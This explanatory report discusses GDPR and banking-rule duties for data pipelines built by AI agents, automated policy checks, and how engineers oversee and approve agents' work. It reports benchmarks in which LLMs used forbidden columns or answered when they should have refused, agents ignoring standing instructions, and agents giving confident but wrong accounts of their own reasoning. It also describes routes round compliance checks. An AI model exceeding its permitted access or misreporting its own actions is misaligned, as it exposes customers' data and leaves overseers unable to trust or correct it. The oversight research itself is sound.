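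The retailer needs a legal basis for this. It would probably rely on its legitimate interests, so it would have to show that it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and that the customers' interests don't outweigh its own. The need is often hard to show. Zanoli and colleagues' advice to sample the real values is sound for the country column, but `SELECT DISTINCT country` is enough for that and doesn't reveal any emails.

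The agent might need to know whether capital letters in email addresses would cause one customer to be counted as two. It can run `COUNTIF(customer_email != LOWER(customer_email))`, which returns only a number. Invented sample rows would also be enough for much of the work, although they contain only the oddities that somebody thought to include.

If the provider acts as a processor, Article 28 also requires a contract in which the provider agrees to follow the retailer's documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, get permission before using subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the provider trains its own models on the rows, it becomes a controller for that use, and the retailer needs a separate justification for sharing them. An engineer who pastes the rows into a personal chatbot account probably has no suitable contract. Hashing the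 addresses first reduces the harm from a leak but doesn't remove these duties, because the provider, as a processor, must still treat the hashed addresses as personal data.

The Paypers reports that the Council's text would generally presume a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. If that becomes law, the legal basis may be easier to establish, but the duty to have a contract is separate.

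### Deleting a customer who keeps coming back

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, such as when the controller no longer needs it. The controller must act without undue delay and normally has a month to tell the person what it has done. It may keep data that another law requires it to keep. Tax law might require the retailer to keep a sale in its accounts, but that wouldn't justify keeping the buyer's email in a table for counting repeat customers.

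Suppose Ben makes a valid request on 10 March, and the agent writes this:

```sql
DELETE FROM order_history
WHERE customer_email = 'ben@example.com';
```

Other tables may store his address as a hash, so a search for the plain address misses them. The deletion job has to hash the address in the same way and search for that hash. The deletion also removes the sale, so revenue for 2 March falls from 425 to 350 the next time the pipeline recalculates it.

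The worst problem appears on 20 March, when an engineer fixes an unrelated fault and runs a backfill from the saved files of raw events, which still contain Ben's order, e2. To avoid duplicates, the pipeline checks whether the id e2 is already in the history. It isn't, because the retailer deleted it, so the pipeline inserts the order again, with Ben's email, and raises no error to alert anyone.

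If the log still contains Ben's email, a pipeline that restores him will meet Kothari's condition that the final table should match a single calculation from the complete log. To catch the error, the reviewer has to remove his email from the reference log too.

There are several ways to reconcile the stored history with the deletion.

| Design | Revenue for 2 March after erasure | What happens when old files replay e2 | Main weakness |
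|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole order | 350 | The order and Ben's email return | Breaks both the accounts and the erasure |
| Blank the email, keep the id and amount | 425 | The pipeline recognises e2 and ignores it | A full rebuild from the files restores the email |
| Also keep a list of erased order ids | 425 | The loading step blanks the email again | Fails if a pipeline bypasses the list |
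| Encrypt each customer's email with its own key, then destroy Ben's key | 425 | The email returns in unreadable form | Earlier unencrypted copies survive |
| Blank the email and delete raw files after 30 days | 425 | After 30 days there is nothing to replay | Engineers cannot correct older errors from the files |

The retailer would probably do best to start with the list of erased ids and a limit on how long it keeps the raw files. The check should be in one loading step that every pipeline reads through. If each pipeline has its own check, an agent that writes a new backfill in June may leave it out. An order id may still lead to Ben through the payment system, so the list can be personal data, and the retailer must restrict access to it. A list of hashed emails would be worse in one respect, because if Ben becomes a customer again in June, the pipeline would strip his email from the new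 orders too, unless it also checked the date of his request.

Destroying an encryption key is attractive when many backups contain copies of the log. The GDPR doesn't specify whether this counts as erasure, and that presumably depends on whether anyone could still recover the address. The EDPB notes that re-identification tends to get easier as technology improves, so someone would have to review that judgment periodically.

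No design keeps the repeat count fully correctable. If Ben ordered on 2 and 3 March, he was a repeat customer on 3 March. Once his email address is deleted, a rebuild can't connect his two orders, and the count falls by one. The retailer could freeze the counts after a month and accept that later corrections won't change them, or it could tolerate the small error. A reviewer can test the choice by erasing Ben, replaying March from the old files, and searching every table for both his email address and its hash.

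### Rules that demand accuracy and a trail

Privacy law mostly pushes the retailer to keep less data, but banks also have rules that push them to keep more. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, published 14 principles on risk data, known as BCBS 239. They are written for the world's most important banks, and the Committee suggests that national regulators apply them to other large banks too. The principles aren't themselves law, but regulators can enforce them through their own powers.

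The principles require a bank to produce accurate, complete and timely figures on its risks, including in a crisis. A bank should compare risk data with its sources and, where appropriate, its accounts, and document how it combines them. An agent could break these rules with `JOIN borrowers USING (borrower_id)`. If the bank has lent three borrowers 10 million, 20 million and 5 million, and the third has no row in the `borrowers` table, the query reports 30 million instead of 35 million. The loan may be missing because of a harmless delay in registration, or it may be one the regulator would ask about. Someone who knows the business must decide whether the gap is material and be able to explain it. An undocumented choice by the agent is a problem even if the total is right, because the bank can't show how it arrived at the figure.

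Article 10 of the EU's AI Act imposes similar duties on data used to train, validate or test high-risk AI systems. The retailer's revenue table isn't covered. But if the retailer used its order history to train a model to assess customers' creditworthiness for paying in instalments, that model would normally count as high-risk. The data would have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. The system's provider would also have to document where the data came from, the original purpose of any personal data, and the steps that cleaned and combined them.

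An inner join that drops customers who checked out as guests could break Article 10 without affecting any revenue figure, because the model would learn nothing about them. A program can count the missing guests. A person has to judge whether they differ from other customers in ways that matter for credit. (Article 14 of the Act separately requires that people can oversee the finished system.)

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed them in an amendment it adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A model that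 goes into service after those dates may be trained on data that pipelines are collecting now, and a team that waits until then to record where the data came from may be unable to find out.

### Law, contract and policy

The source of a governance rule determines who can make an exception to it. But an agent may find all its rules in one standards file, where "do not export customer data" looks the same whatever its source.

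| Origin | Example for the retailer | Who can allow an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Keep emails no longer than the purpose requires | Nobody at the retailer, beyond the exceptions in the law |
| Contract | Show a supplier's prices only to the buying team | The supplier |
| Internal policy | Delete every reporting table after 24 months | Whoever the policy names, such as the head of data |

A manager's approval may resolve a breach of internal policy, but not a breach of the GDPR. A pipeline that follows the policy can still break the law, since a 24-month retention period may be too long for a table of emails. Legal and contractual rules overlap when a law requires a contract, as Article 28 of the GDPR does for processors.

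### Who answers for the agent's code

The GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with its principles and for being able to show that it complies. An agent has no legal personality, so it can't be a controller or a processor, and it can't pay a fine. If the retailer runs a pipeline that shows Ana's email to every store manager, the retailer is responsible, just as it would be if an employee had written the query.

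The agent's provider has its own duties over the data it handles as a processor. It may owe Ana compensation if it breaches those duties or departs from the retailer's instructions. It doesn't become responsible for the retailer's purposes merely because its model wrote the SQL. The provider's contract with the retailer might let the retailer recover some of its losses, but Ana and the regulator can still pursue the retailer.

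Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the principles, the right to erasure or the rules on transfers. The upper limits for Articles 25, 28 and 30 are half as high. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the CJEU held that a fine requires intent or negligence, but that a company is liable for anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, even if management didn't know. The ruling didn't concern AI, but a retailer that ran an agent's code without a competent review would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

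An engineer who follows the employer's instructions isn't normally the controller, though the employer may discipline someone who approves code carelessly. An engineer who copied the emails for a private business would become a controller for that use.

If the email addresses reach people who should not have seen them, the retailer normally has 72 hours after it learns of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put customers at risk. Lewis Silkin reports that the Council would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only when a high risk is likely. Under either rule, the retailer would need to establish quickly which tables held the addresses, who opened those tables and which version of the code put the addresses there.

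## What automated compliance checks can and cannot decide

A retailer can trace leaked email addresses much faster if its platform has already recorded which tables each source column feeds. A program can also use that record to look for problems before a pipeline runs. In this approach, called policy as code, someone writes a governance rule in a form that a program can test, and the program applies it to every pull request. A full system works in five steps.

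1. A classifier labels the source columns that contain personal data.
2. A lineage tool copies each label to every column derived from a labelled one.
3. When an agent opens a pull request, a program tests the code against the written policies and blocks the merge if it breaks one.
4. When the pipeline runs, the warehouse masks labelled columns or refuses access to them.
5. The platform stores the results for an auditor.

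The same idea can apply to agents that operate pipelines. *Governing Cloud Data Pipelines with Agentic AI* (2025) describes a design in which agents only propose changes, and the platform checks each one against its governance policies before carrying it out.

### One policy applied to the retailer's table

Suppose the retailer's policy is "no personal column in a table open to all analysts". In readable pseudocode:

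```
for each table that the pull request creates or changes:
    if all analysts can read the table:
        for each column in the table:
            if the column has the label "personal":
                block the merge and report the column
```

The classifier has labelled `customer_email` in the order events. The agent's original query keeps each day's addresses in the `customers` column, and the pull request opens the table to all analysts. The lineage tool reads the query and produces this list:

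| Output column | Source column | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `store` | `store` | None | Pass |
| `day` | `time` | None | Pass |
| `revenue` | `amount` | None | Pass |
| `customers` | `customer_email` | Personal | Block |

The program blocks the merge. A simpler check that searched for output columns called "email" would have missed this one.

The agent then replaces the list of addresses with `repeat_customers`, a count. The lineage tool still traces the new column to `customer_email`, so the program blocks the merge again, this time unnecessarily. To allow the count, the retailer needs a list of operations that remove a label. If counting is on the list, the merge goes ahead and the table shows revenue of 425 and one repeat customer. Each entry on the list is a judgment about privacy, although it may look like a technical setting.

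The label also covers less than the law does. The retailer uses "personal" for columns that identify a customer directly, such as names, emails and phone numbers. Under the GDPR, the 250 that Ana spent is also personal data if the retailer can link the order to her. But a policy that blocked every column about an identifiable customer's order would leave the analysts with very little data.

The check depends on accurate lineage. In *LINEAGEX*, Zhang, Miao and Wang (2025) built a tool that infers lineage by parsing SQL, because they found that existing systems either added overhead or weren't accurate enough. Many pipelines also contain steps in Python or other languages, which an SQL parser can't parse. *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale* (2025) tested eight language models on pipeline scripts in several languages, and larger models consistently did better. When a tool misses a link, the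 label isn't passed to the columns downstream, so a cautious policy would also block any column of unknown origin.

### After the merge

A pre-merge test won't run again unless someone changes the pipeline, but access to the data can change in the meantime. A table that only the finance team could read in March may be open to all analysts by July, so the warehouse has to enforce the policy as well. AWS's *Sample privacy-related policies* gives examples of rules that limit data use, disclosure and transfers abroad. It notes that many organisations handling sensitive data concentrate on prevention and add controls that detect and respond to problems.

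Masking is a common form of prevention. The warehouse shows the real address to people with permission and something like `*****` to everyone else. Fei and Yang (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* that a database may mask values without an error message, which makes the effects hard to debug.

If the retailer's pipeline runs under an account that sees only masked emails, the query treats all of a store's orders as one customer's. It still correctly reports one repeat customer for the three orders of 2 March, but it will never report more than one for any store on any day. The privacy control has broken the query without raising an error, and the usual snapshot test can't detect the problem.

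A record that a check passed is of little use to an auditor by itself. The platform should also store the versions of the code and policy, and the labels and lineage as they stood at the time, so that an auditor can repeat the check. If someone discovers in June that a column should have had a label since March, the stored lineage shows which tables the column's data has reached.

### Three ways to get past the policy

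The first is a hash. Suppose someone at the retailer believed that hashed email addresses were anonymous and put `SHA256` on the list of operations that remove a label. The agent adds a column of hashed emails, the lineage tool drops the label, and the program passes the table. Analysts can still identify Ana from her hash. The retailer can fix this by taking `SHA256` off the list, but only after someone notices the mistake.

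Free text is harder to check. Suppose a cashier types "email ana@example.com when the boots arrive" into a column called `order_note`. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) classifies a column by giving a language model the column's name and five of its values. If one note in a hundred contains an email address, five notes chosen at random have a 95% chance of containing none.

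The retailer could scan every note instead. This works well for email addresses, because they have a recognisable format. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), all four detectors found at least 99.4% of them. But one found only 29.8% of driving licence numbers under the test data's original labels, and 87.0% under a revised set. *REDACT* (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 records covering many kinds of personal information. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.636 out of 1, and Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source tool, scored 0.195. Presidio did worst on the most sensitive information, finding only 7% of it.

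The policy can also fail when every label is right, because it tests one table at a time. Suppose one open table lists order numbers with delivery postcodes, and another lists order numbers with customers' dates of birth. Thousands of people share Ben's postcode and thousands share his date of birth, but he may be the only person with both. An analyst who joins the tables can find his order and then look up what he spent. The retailer could forbid any pipeline from putting both columns in one table, but an analyst could still join the tables in a private query months after both pipelines have passed the check.

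### A classifier that finds 95% of personal columns

In a hypothetical warehouse with 2,000 columns, 200 contain personal data, and the classifier finds 95% of those 200 and misses ten. The lineage tool has no label to copy from those ten, so if each feeds three tables, another 30 columns have no label either. The pre-merge test passes all 40, the warehouse doesn't mask them, and the auditor's records show that every check succeeded. More checks that use the same labels won't reveal the mistake.

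Real classifiers come close to that figure at best. *Making Databases Searchable with Deep Context* (2026) reports a system that found 95% of personal data, with 91% of what it flagged correct, and describes this as suitable for production. Those rates would mean ten missed columns and about 19 false alarms in the hypothetical warehouse. Telkamp and Hulsebos tested 2,061 columns from real tables. Their method found up to 94% of the personal ones, compared with 63% for existing commercial tools. At 63%, the retailer would miss 74 of its 200 personal columns.

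Old warehouses may be harder still, because classifiers depend heavily on column names, and a column of customer email addresses may be called `t_92.o_4` instead of `customer_email`. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (Helwig, 2026) compared a language model's descriptions of what columns meant with human-written documentation. The model scored 0.752 with the column names visible and 0.074 without them.

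Checking a random sample by hand is sensible, but it can easily miss rare errors. In the hypothetical warehouse, an engineer who inspects 100 of the 1,791 columns that the classifier didn't flag has only a 44% chance of finding at least one of the ten it missed.

A test that doesn't use the labels would help more. The retailer could add an invented customer to a test copy of the data, run the pipelines, and search every open table for that customer's email address and its plain hash. The search would find the address in a free-text note or a badly named column if the invented customer had an entry there. It would miss a hash made with a secret key.

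### Telling the agent about the policy

The retailer can also put the policy in the agent's instructions, so that the agent writes fewer queries that the program has to block. Fei and Yang tested how well this works for single queries. They took existing sets of questions about 53 databases and added invented job roles, each with permission to use certain columns, which gave 21,502 cases. In each case, a model received the question and the role's permissions and had to write a permitted query or refuse.

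The table below shows how often, as a percentage of all cases, a model used something forbidden or answered when it should have refused. The three question sets are ordered from easiest to hardest.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

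Violations became more common as queries needed more joins, which is a concern for pipelines because they routinely join tables. Without restrictions, Snowflake's specialist SQL model wrote correct queries about as often as GPT-5 on the middle set, so skill at SQL is a poor guide to compliance. All four models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may do better.

Some of these violations would not have exposed forbidden data. On the middle set, GPT-5-mini had about 194 violations in each round of 1,534 questions. In 126 of them, it answered a question it should have refused but used only permitted columns, so the user would get a misleading answer.

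Hiding the forbidden columns from GPT-5-mini raised its violation rate from 12.7% to 26.8%, and the number of queries that used a real but forbidden column rose from 69 to 144. Other models improved, but their violation rates stayed high. Hiding a column is no substitute for denying access to it, because a model can easily guess that a table of customers has a column called `email`.

Fei and Yang agree that the database should still enforce permissions. That may not be enough for a generated pipeline, because the pipeline's service account may have permission to run a query that an analyst could not.

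### A policy on how a column is used

The retailer's policy covers only what ends up in the table. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) uses a more detailed policy. A column may be public, hidden, usable only in a query's conditions, or usable only inside a count, sum or average. As the model writes each column name in a query, the paper's software removes forbidden columns from the model's choices. If no permitted column is left, the software refuses the request.

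On 19,624 questions from another team's benchmark, this method let no violations through. Models that were only told about the policy violated it in 1.7% to 40.9% of cases, depending on the model. When each model checked its own query, violations remained in 0.5% to 28.8% of cases. The retailer could get a similar guarantee from a program that parses each finished query and rejects any that violate the policy. But with earlier intervention, the model more often finds a permitted alternative, such as an average salary instead of a list of salaries.

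The software has two practical limits. It has to control the model's choice of words, so Miyamoto and colleagues could use it only with open models. A compliant query may also still be wrong. On the questions the policy allowed, their largest model's queries returned the correct result 48.2% of the time on one set and 18.2% on another.

Even a detailed policy can block a useful query or let private information through. If the retailer allows emails only inside counts, the agent can count distinct customers but can't group orders by email, which is the usual way to find who ordered twice. If it allows emails only in conditions, an analyst can ask for total spending `WHERE customer_email = 'ana@example.com'`. The answer, 350, is exactly what Ana spent on 2 March, even though her address never appears in the output. Miyamoto and colleagues' guarantee applies to each query separately, so it doesn't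 cover what someone can learn by combining several. Fei and Yang also leave out this kind of inference, for example working out a hidden salary from an hourly wage and the hours worked.

### Language models as compliance reviewers

Another option is to have a language model check the code directly against the law. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested this on 15 Android apps in which people had marked 1,951 GDPR violations. It compared eight language models with a rule-based checker, a model that could look up similar examples, and an agent with tools for searching code and reading the law.

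| Task | Best method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Name a violated article, given a whole file | Agent with tools | 17.38% |
| Name a violated article, given the relevant lines | Qwen2.5-72B | 61.60% |
| List every violated article for a piece of code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.75% |

The first two scores are the percentage of cases in which the method's first answer was right. The third penalises both missed and false findings, and is averaged over the articles. The 61.60% score comes from a task in which someone had already found the offending lines. A reviewer checking a pull request has to find them first, so the first row is closer to the real job.

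The model that could look up examples gave a correct first answer for only 7.34% of files, even though its library included the benchmark's own annotated violations. The benchmark is also a poor measure of false alarms, because Ran and colleagues built its cases from recorded violations. It might not expose a reviewer that objected to everything, even though such a reviewer would be useless to the retailer.

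A model can also approve something too readily. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to judge whether a company had met its duty to disclose its processors. The model noted that the company had published its list of processors on 20 October 2021 and declared it compliant without checking the regulation's conditions on timing. The paper's method turns regulations into executable code, so that a program tests such conditions explicitly. This makes a timing condition less likely to be missed, provided the code includes every condition in the regulation.

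None of these experiments follows personal data through a whole pipeline. Fei and Yang tested single queries, as did Miyamoto and colleagues, while Ran and colleagues tested mobile apps. Benchmarks that use whole pipelines measure other things. Meng and colleagues compare their benchmark with eight others on seven features, and compliance isn't one of them. *DataGovBench* (2025) has 150 "data governance" tasks, but they involve jobs such as removing duplicates, filling in missing values and labelling records.

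Nobody can yet give a retailer a reliable figure for how often an agent's pipelines break privacy rules, or how many of those breaches automated checks would catch. *Can AI autonomously build, operate, and use the entire data stack?* (2025) is optimistic about agents in general, but concludes that AI techniques "need significant work" before they help with governance.

### Which duties a program can decide

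An automated check can decide a compliance question when the answer is in the code, the data or an approved list. For most legal duties, these contain only part of the answer.

| Duty | A program can decide | A program can only flag | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Whether a labelled column reaches an open table | A personal column that no later query uses | Whether the field is necessary |
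| Purpose limitation | Whether the declared purpose is on the approved list | A pipeline that joins orders to a mailing list | Whether a new purpose is compatible |
| Storage limitation | Whether each table has a deletion date | A table that outlasts its source | How long the purpose requires |
| Transfers | Whether the storage location is on the approved list | An export to a new recipient | Whether a legal ground covers the transfer |
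| Erasure | Whether a deleted email still appears in a table | A table that still holds the customer's order ids | Whether another law requires the retailer to keep the data |

Purpose is especially hard to check because it isn't in the code. Ran and colleagues give the example of a line that reads a phone's device identifier. The app might use the identifier for security or to track people without consent, and the line is the same in both cases. Similarly, `SELECT customer_email` could be the first step in sending receipts or choosing who gets discounts. A program can require the agent to declare a purpose, but it can't verify the declaration.

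Flags are still useful if people understand what they mean. *PrivDev* (2026) links 122 types of data that a code scanner can detect to categories of personal data and then to "potentially relevant" parts of the GDPR. An engineer who has never read Article 5 would learn that an email address raises a question about it, but someone the retailer has authorised to decide still has to answer that question. The danger is that a busy team will assume that code without a flag complies.

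### The case for building the rules into the platform

The consultancy Thoughtworks argues for more automation. Under what it calls computational governance, the platform automatically enforces rules on quality, access, sharing and privacy, replacing manual audits and approval gates. Thoughtworks says this makes it "very difficult, if not impossible" for people or AI to do the wrong thing with data.

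There is a good case for automating compliance checks when a program can decide the question. An agent can produce pipelines faster than a privacy team can read them, and a program applies the same checks to every pipeline. People also tend to judge code by whether it works. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026), a study of Android apps, warns that when developers judge generated code this way, patterns that risk collecting too much data may spread.

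Enforcing a rule in code is also more dependable than asking a model to follow it. Helwig's system originally told the model in its prompt not to describe columns without enough evidence. With the same system, one model described 42% of columns and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 82%. When Helwig moved the rule into code, no model could describe a column without evidence.

A passed check shows only that the pipeline conforms to the written rule. If the rule is too narrow, the platform will apply the mistake to every pipeline. The retailer's policy would pass a table that only the marketing team can access, where customers' emails are deleted after 24 months and people's purchases are used to decide who gets a discount. The policy doesn't test whether using purchases for that purpose is lawful.

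HKU SPACE's *Agentic Data Operations Platform (ADOP)*, a repost of an article by two Amazon Web Services employees, describes an Amazon platform whose agents build pipelines in a development environment. Production runs the same code that an engineer reviewed, without calling a model. The platform also records what each agent intended, which tool it chose and what happened, which gives an auditor evidence of how the pipeline was built as well as of the result.

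For each set of regulations, the company writes a prompt that tells the agents which controls to apply. The article presents having the legal team review this prompt instead of the code as an advantage. Lawyers can read a prompt more easily, but their approval of the prompt doesn't show that the agents followed it. The article also warns that generated masking rules, retention policies and access controls may be "incomplete or subtly wrong", and tells companies to treat each one as unverified until their legal or compliance team has validated it.

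Lawyers who can't read SQL could review example tables instead. The retailer could show them four small tables for 2 March: one with email addresses, one with hashed addresses, one with only the repeat-customer count, and one with a cashier's note that mentions Ana. The lawyers decide which tables all analysts may see, and an engineer turns their answers into tests of the policy. If the program passes a table that the lawyers rejected, the policy needs correcting before anyone uses it to approve an agent's work.

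## How engineers supervise agents and decide what needs approval

The retailer's lawyers and engineers write a policy test that restricts the agent before it starts work. Engineers also supervise agents while they plan, while they run and after they finish. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they do this.

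The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Thirteen of the developers had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who had trouble recruiting at other firms because confidentiality agreements made developers there reluctant to talk. The researchers chose people for their experience with agents and did not look for data engineers. Only one participant gave data science or machine learning as their role. The study relies on what developers said they do, so it can't measure how many errors each habit catches.

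### Before, during and after the agent's work

Before giving the agent a task, some developers restricted what it could do without asking and wrote standing instructions in a file in the repository. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. The retailer could similarly deny the agent access to `customer_email` and state in the instructions that the finance team owns the definition of revenue. Denying access is the stronger limit because the warehouse enforces it, whereas the agent may ignore an instruction. One developer said the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off "on a tangent". Other developers left the default settings alone, and several felt they had little control over the agent anyway.

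The developers also planned the work with the agent. They corrected its draft plans, sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves, and split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. The retailer's engineer might do the same by asking for revenue first, checking that it is 425, and only then asking for the count of repeat customers. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision and then a different one hours later.

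They found it hard to judge how much detail a plan needed. One complained that an agent told to stop at a certain point on a route would write that stop into the code, when the code needed a setting for how long to stop. Similarly, if an engineer mentions that store 7 is closed for repairs, the agent may write `WHERE store != 7`, and the table will still leave out store 7 after it reopens.

Few developers monitored the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this resulted from the planning. The agents had small tasks, which one developer said took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so it was easier to wait for the result. The reasoning was also unreliable. Another developer estimated that 10% of the time the agent was wrong about why it had done something, but still sounded confident. Correcting an agent partway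 through seldom worked either, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Some developers noticed problems only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

Waiting for the result instead of watching the agent makes sense if the result shows everything that matters. It won't show whether the agent read customers' emails while sampling rows, but someone watching would probably be too late to stop a query that takes a second. Watching may matter more for agents that run for hours, which the study hardly covered.

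The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. They compared the changed files, ran tests and sometimes asked another model to judge the result. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Spending less time reviewing prototypes is sensible as long as they are used only as prototypes. But a revenue table that began as a manager's experiment may end up in the monthly accounts without anyone having reviewed it for that purpose.

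Review was slow because the developers hadn't written the code and understood it only superficially. They also had more to read after each repair. If the retailer's engineer asks the agent to stop counting Ben's order twice, the agent may change something else in the same query, so the engineer has to check the whole query again.

### Four shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers used four shortcuts to cope with this work. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to fast and complex systems rather than laziness. That may describe the developers fairly, but whether a shortcut is safe depends on what it can miss.

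One shortcut is to treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did. Several developers put most of their effort into the plan and paid little attention to the later steps. But even a plan that the code follows faithfully can leave out the detail that causes a failure. For the retailer, the plan might be to "ignore any order already in the history", and the code might do exactly that but still count both copies of e3 when they arrive in the same batch.

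Developers also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One said it was easier to review test results than to go through the code. Kothari's experiment shows how dangerous this can be. Every Claude Sonnet 5 pipeline passed the snapshot test, but later almost half of those that didn't crash failed silently.

Another developer suggested, more cautiously, that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the user wanted. The retailer could partly do this by writing its own tests for late and duplicate orders, but it would still need tests for cost, design and privacy.

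The third shortcut is to skim. One developer glanced at the names and inputs of each function before pushing the code, and another asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. A diagram could quickly show that the pipeline reads the customer table unnecessarily, but it wouldn't show that the query contains `SUM(DISTINCT amount)`, which differs from the correct version by one word.

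Finally, developers trusted the agent more when they knew less. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought they "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they gave similar answers. Agreement helps if the agents tend to make different mistakes. But all eleven models in Kothari's tests had more trouble with repeated data than with late data, so two agents could easily agree on a query that counts e3 twice.

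### The case for matching approval to risk

Engineers take these shortcuts because they can't examine everything closely. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes deciding in advance which changes deserve their attention. Kang argues that the amount of scrutiny should depend on the risk of each change, because reviewing everything is too slow and reviewing nothing leaves the organisation unaccountable.

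Kang cites other people's research to support the claim about speed. AI tools have made developers 20–56% faster on well-defined tasks, but the most rigorous trial found that they made experienced developers 19% slower, and review times have risen by 91%. The software company Atlassian also found human feedback on its agents costly. None of this shows that full review is always impractical. A team with three changes a week could read them all. But if the retailer's agents produce 40 changes a week and each careful review takes 45 minutes, reviewing them all takes 30 hours, which is most of one engineer's week.

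The accountability argument is strongest for regulated work. Kang cites the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy, which requires human participation or oversight when a bank uses AI for functions such as approving credit. The retailer isn't subject to that policy, but if nobody reads its pipelines, it has less evidence that it took reasonable care. Automated tests can supply some of that evidence for a minor change, but a signature from someone who didn't read the code adds very little.

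Scrutiny should match risk, which means a team has to know the risk first. With pipelines, much of the risk comes from how a table is used later. A wrong daily revenue figure does little harm on a dashboard, but it could do more if the same figure is used to decide a store manager's bonus. Kang acknowledges that the system can misclassify a change when the information about it is wrong but looks certain.

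Kang sorts changes into three tiers based on whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how close the code is to customers, whether the team can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data are.

| Tier | What people do | Evidence the team keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then approve the release | Everything below, plus the reasons for approving the approach and any edits the reviewer made |
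| One approval | Approve the release after the agent has written and tested the code | Everything below, plus the reviewer's identity and a signed authorisation |
| Monitoring only | Step in if monitoring finds an anomaly | The classification, a trace of the agent's work, test results, security scans and monitoring records |

The records form a chain, so later tampering would be detectable. An auditor could see from them who approved the retailer's table and when, but not whether that person understood the query.

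Kang estimates that this system keeps 84–97% of the speed of agents working without oversight. The central figure comes from assuming that 70% of changes need only monitoring and keep 98% of their speed, 20% need one approval and keep 85%, and 10% need two approvals and keep 55%:

`0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% = 91%`

All those inputs are assumptions. If a data team handled so much personal data that the shares were 30%, 40% and 30%, the same formula would give 80%. Nobody has yet reported results from production use of the system. The calculation also leaves out errors, so it can't show whether the lighter tiers let more errors through.

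A team can move a type of change to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive releases without anomalies, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of those changes and the compliance function agrees. This is a weak test for pipelines because nobody notices a silent failure, so 20 releases with wrong revenue figures could all pass.

### Four changes to the retailer's pipeline

The retailer could sort its own changes into Kang's tiers by asking whether it can undo them, whether they involve personal data, and who uses the result.

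| Change | Can the retailer undo it? | Personal data | Who uses the result | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the engineers when a store has no row for the day | Yes | No | The engineers | Monitoring only |
| Subtract refunds from revenue | The table, but not decisions based on it | No | Store managers and finance | One approval |
| Add hashed customer emails for analysts | Only until someone copies them | Yes | All analysts | Two approvals |
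| Delete raw order files after 30 days | No | Yes | Anyone who runs a backfill | Two approvals |

The finance team has to decide whether a refund belongs to the day of the sale or the day of the return, so the approval gate for subtracting refunds should name someone from finance. An engineer could approve the one line of code in a minute but may be the wrong person to ask. For deleting raw files, the approval before coding matters most, because someone can still ask then how far back the engineers need to run backfills.

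Kang's published decision rules would instead require only monitoring for all four changes if the retailer classed them as internal reporting. The rules consider reversibility and personal data only when a change affects customers indirectly, so an agent could permanently delete internal personal data without approval. This conflicts with Kang's description of the lightest tier as containing only changes that are low-risk on every property.

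The order of the rules causes another problem. The program applies the first rule that fits. It assigns one approval to any non-regulated change that directly affects customers before it checks whether the classification is uncertain, which would require two approvals. An uncertain internal change can therefore get more scrutiny than an equally uncertain change that directly affects customers, even though Kang claims that raising a risk never lowers the tier. The retailer could avoid both faults by answering every question separately and then using the strictest tier that any answer requires.

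### Letting a policy approve the agent's proposals

The retailer could have a program make some of these approvals. *Governing Cloud Data Pipelines with Agentic AI* applies this idea to pipelines that are already running. Agents propose actions, and a program decides whether to allow them by applying written policies on matters such as cost, access and compliance. Separate agents look for anomalies, propose changes to computing resources, detect changes in the incoming columns and recommend how to recover from failures. The language models are not allowed to write executable code, so this is a way to supervise how pipelines run, not how they are built.

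In tests on public and synthetic data, the system reduced manual interventions by over 70%, recovery time by about 45% and cost by about 25%. The baseline was a static system that had automatic scaling switched off and needed a person to step in after a preset number of failed retries. A team that already uses automatic scaling would probably gain less.

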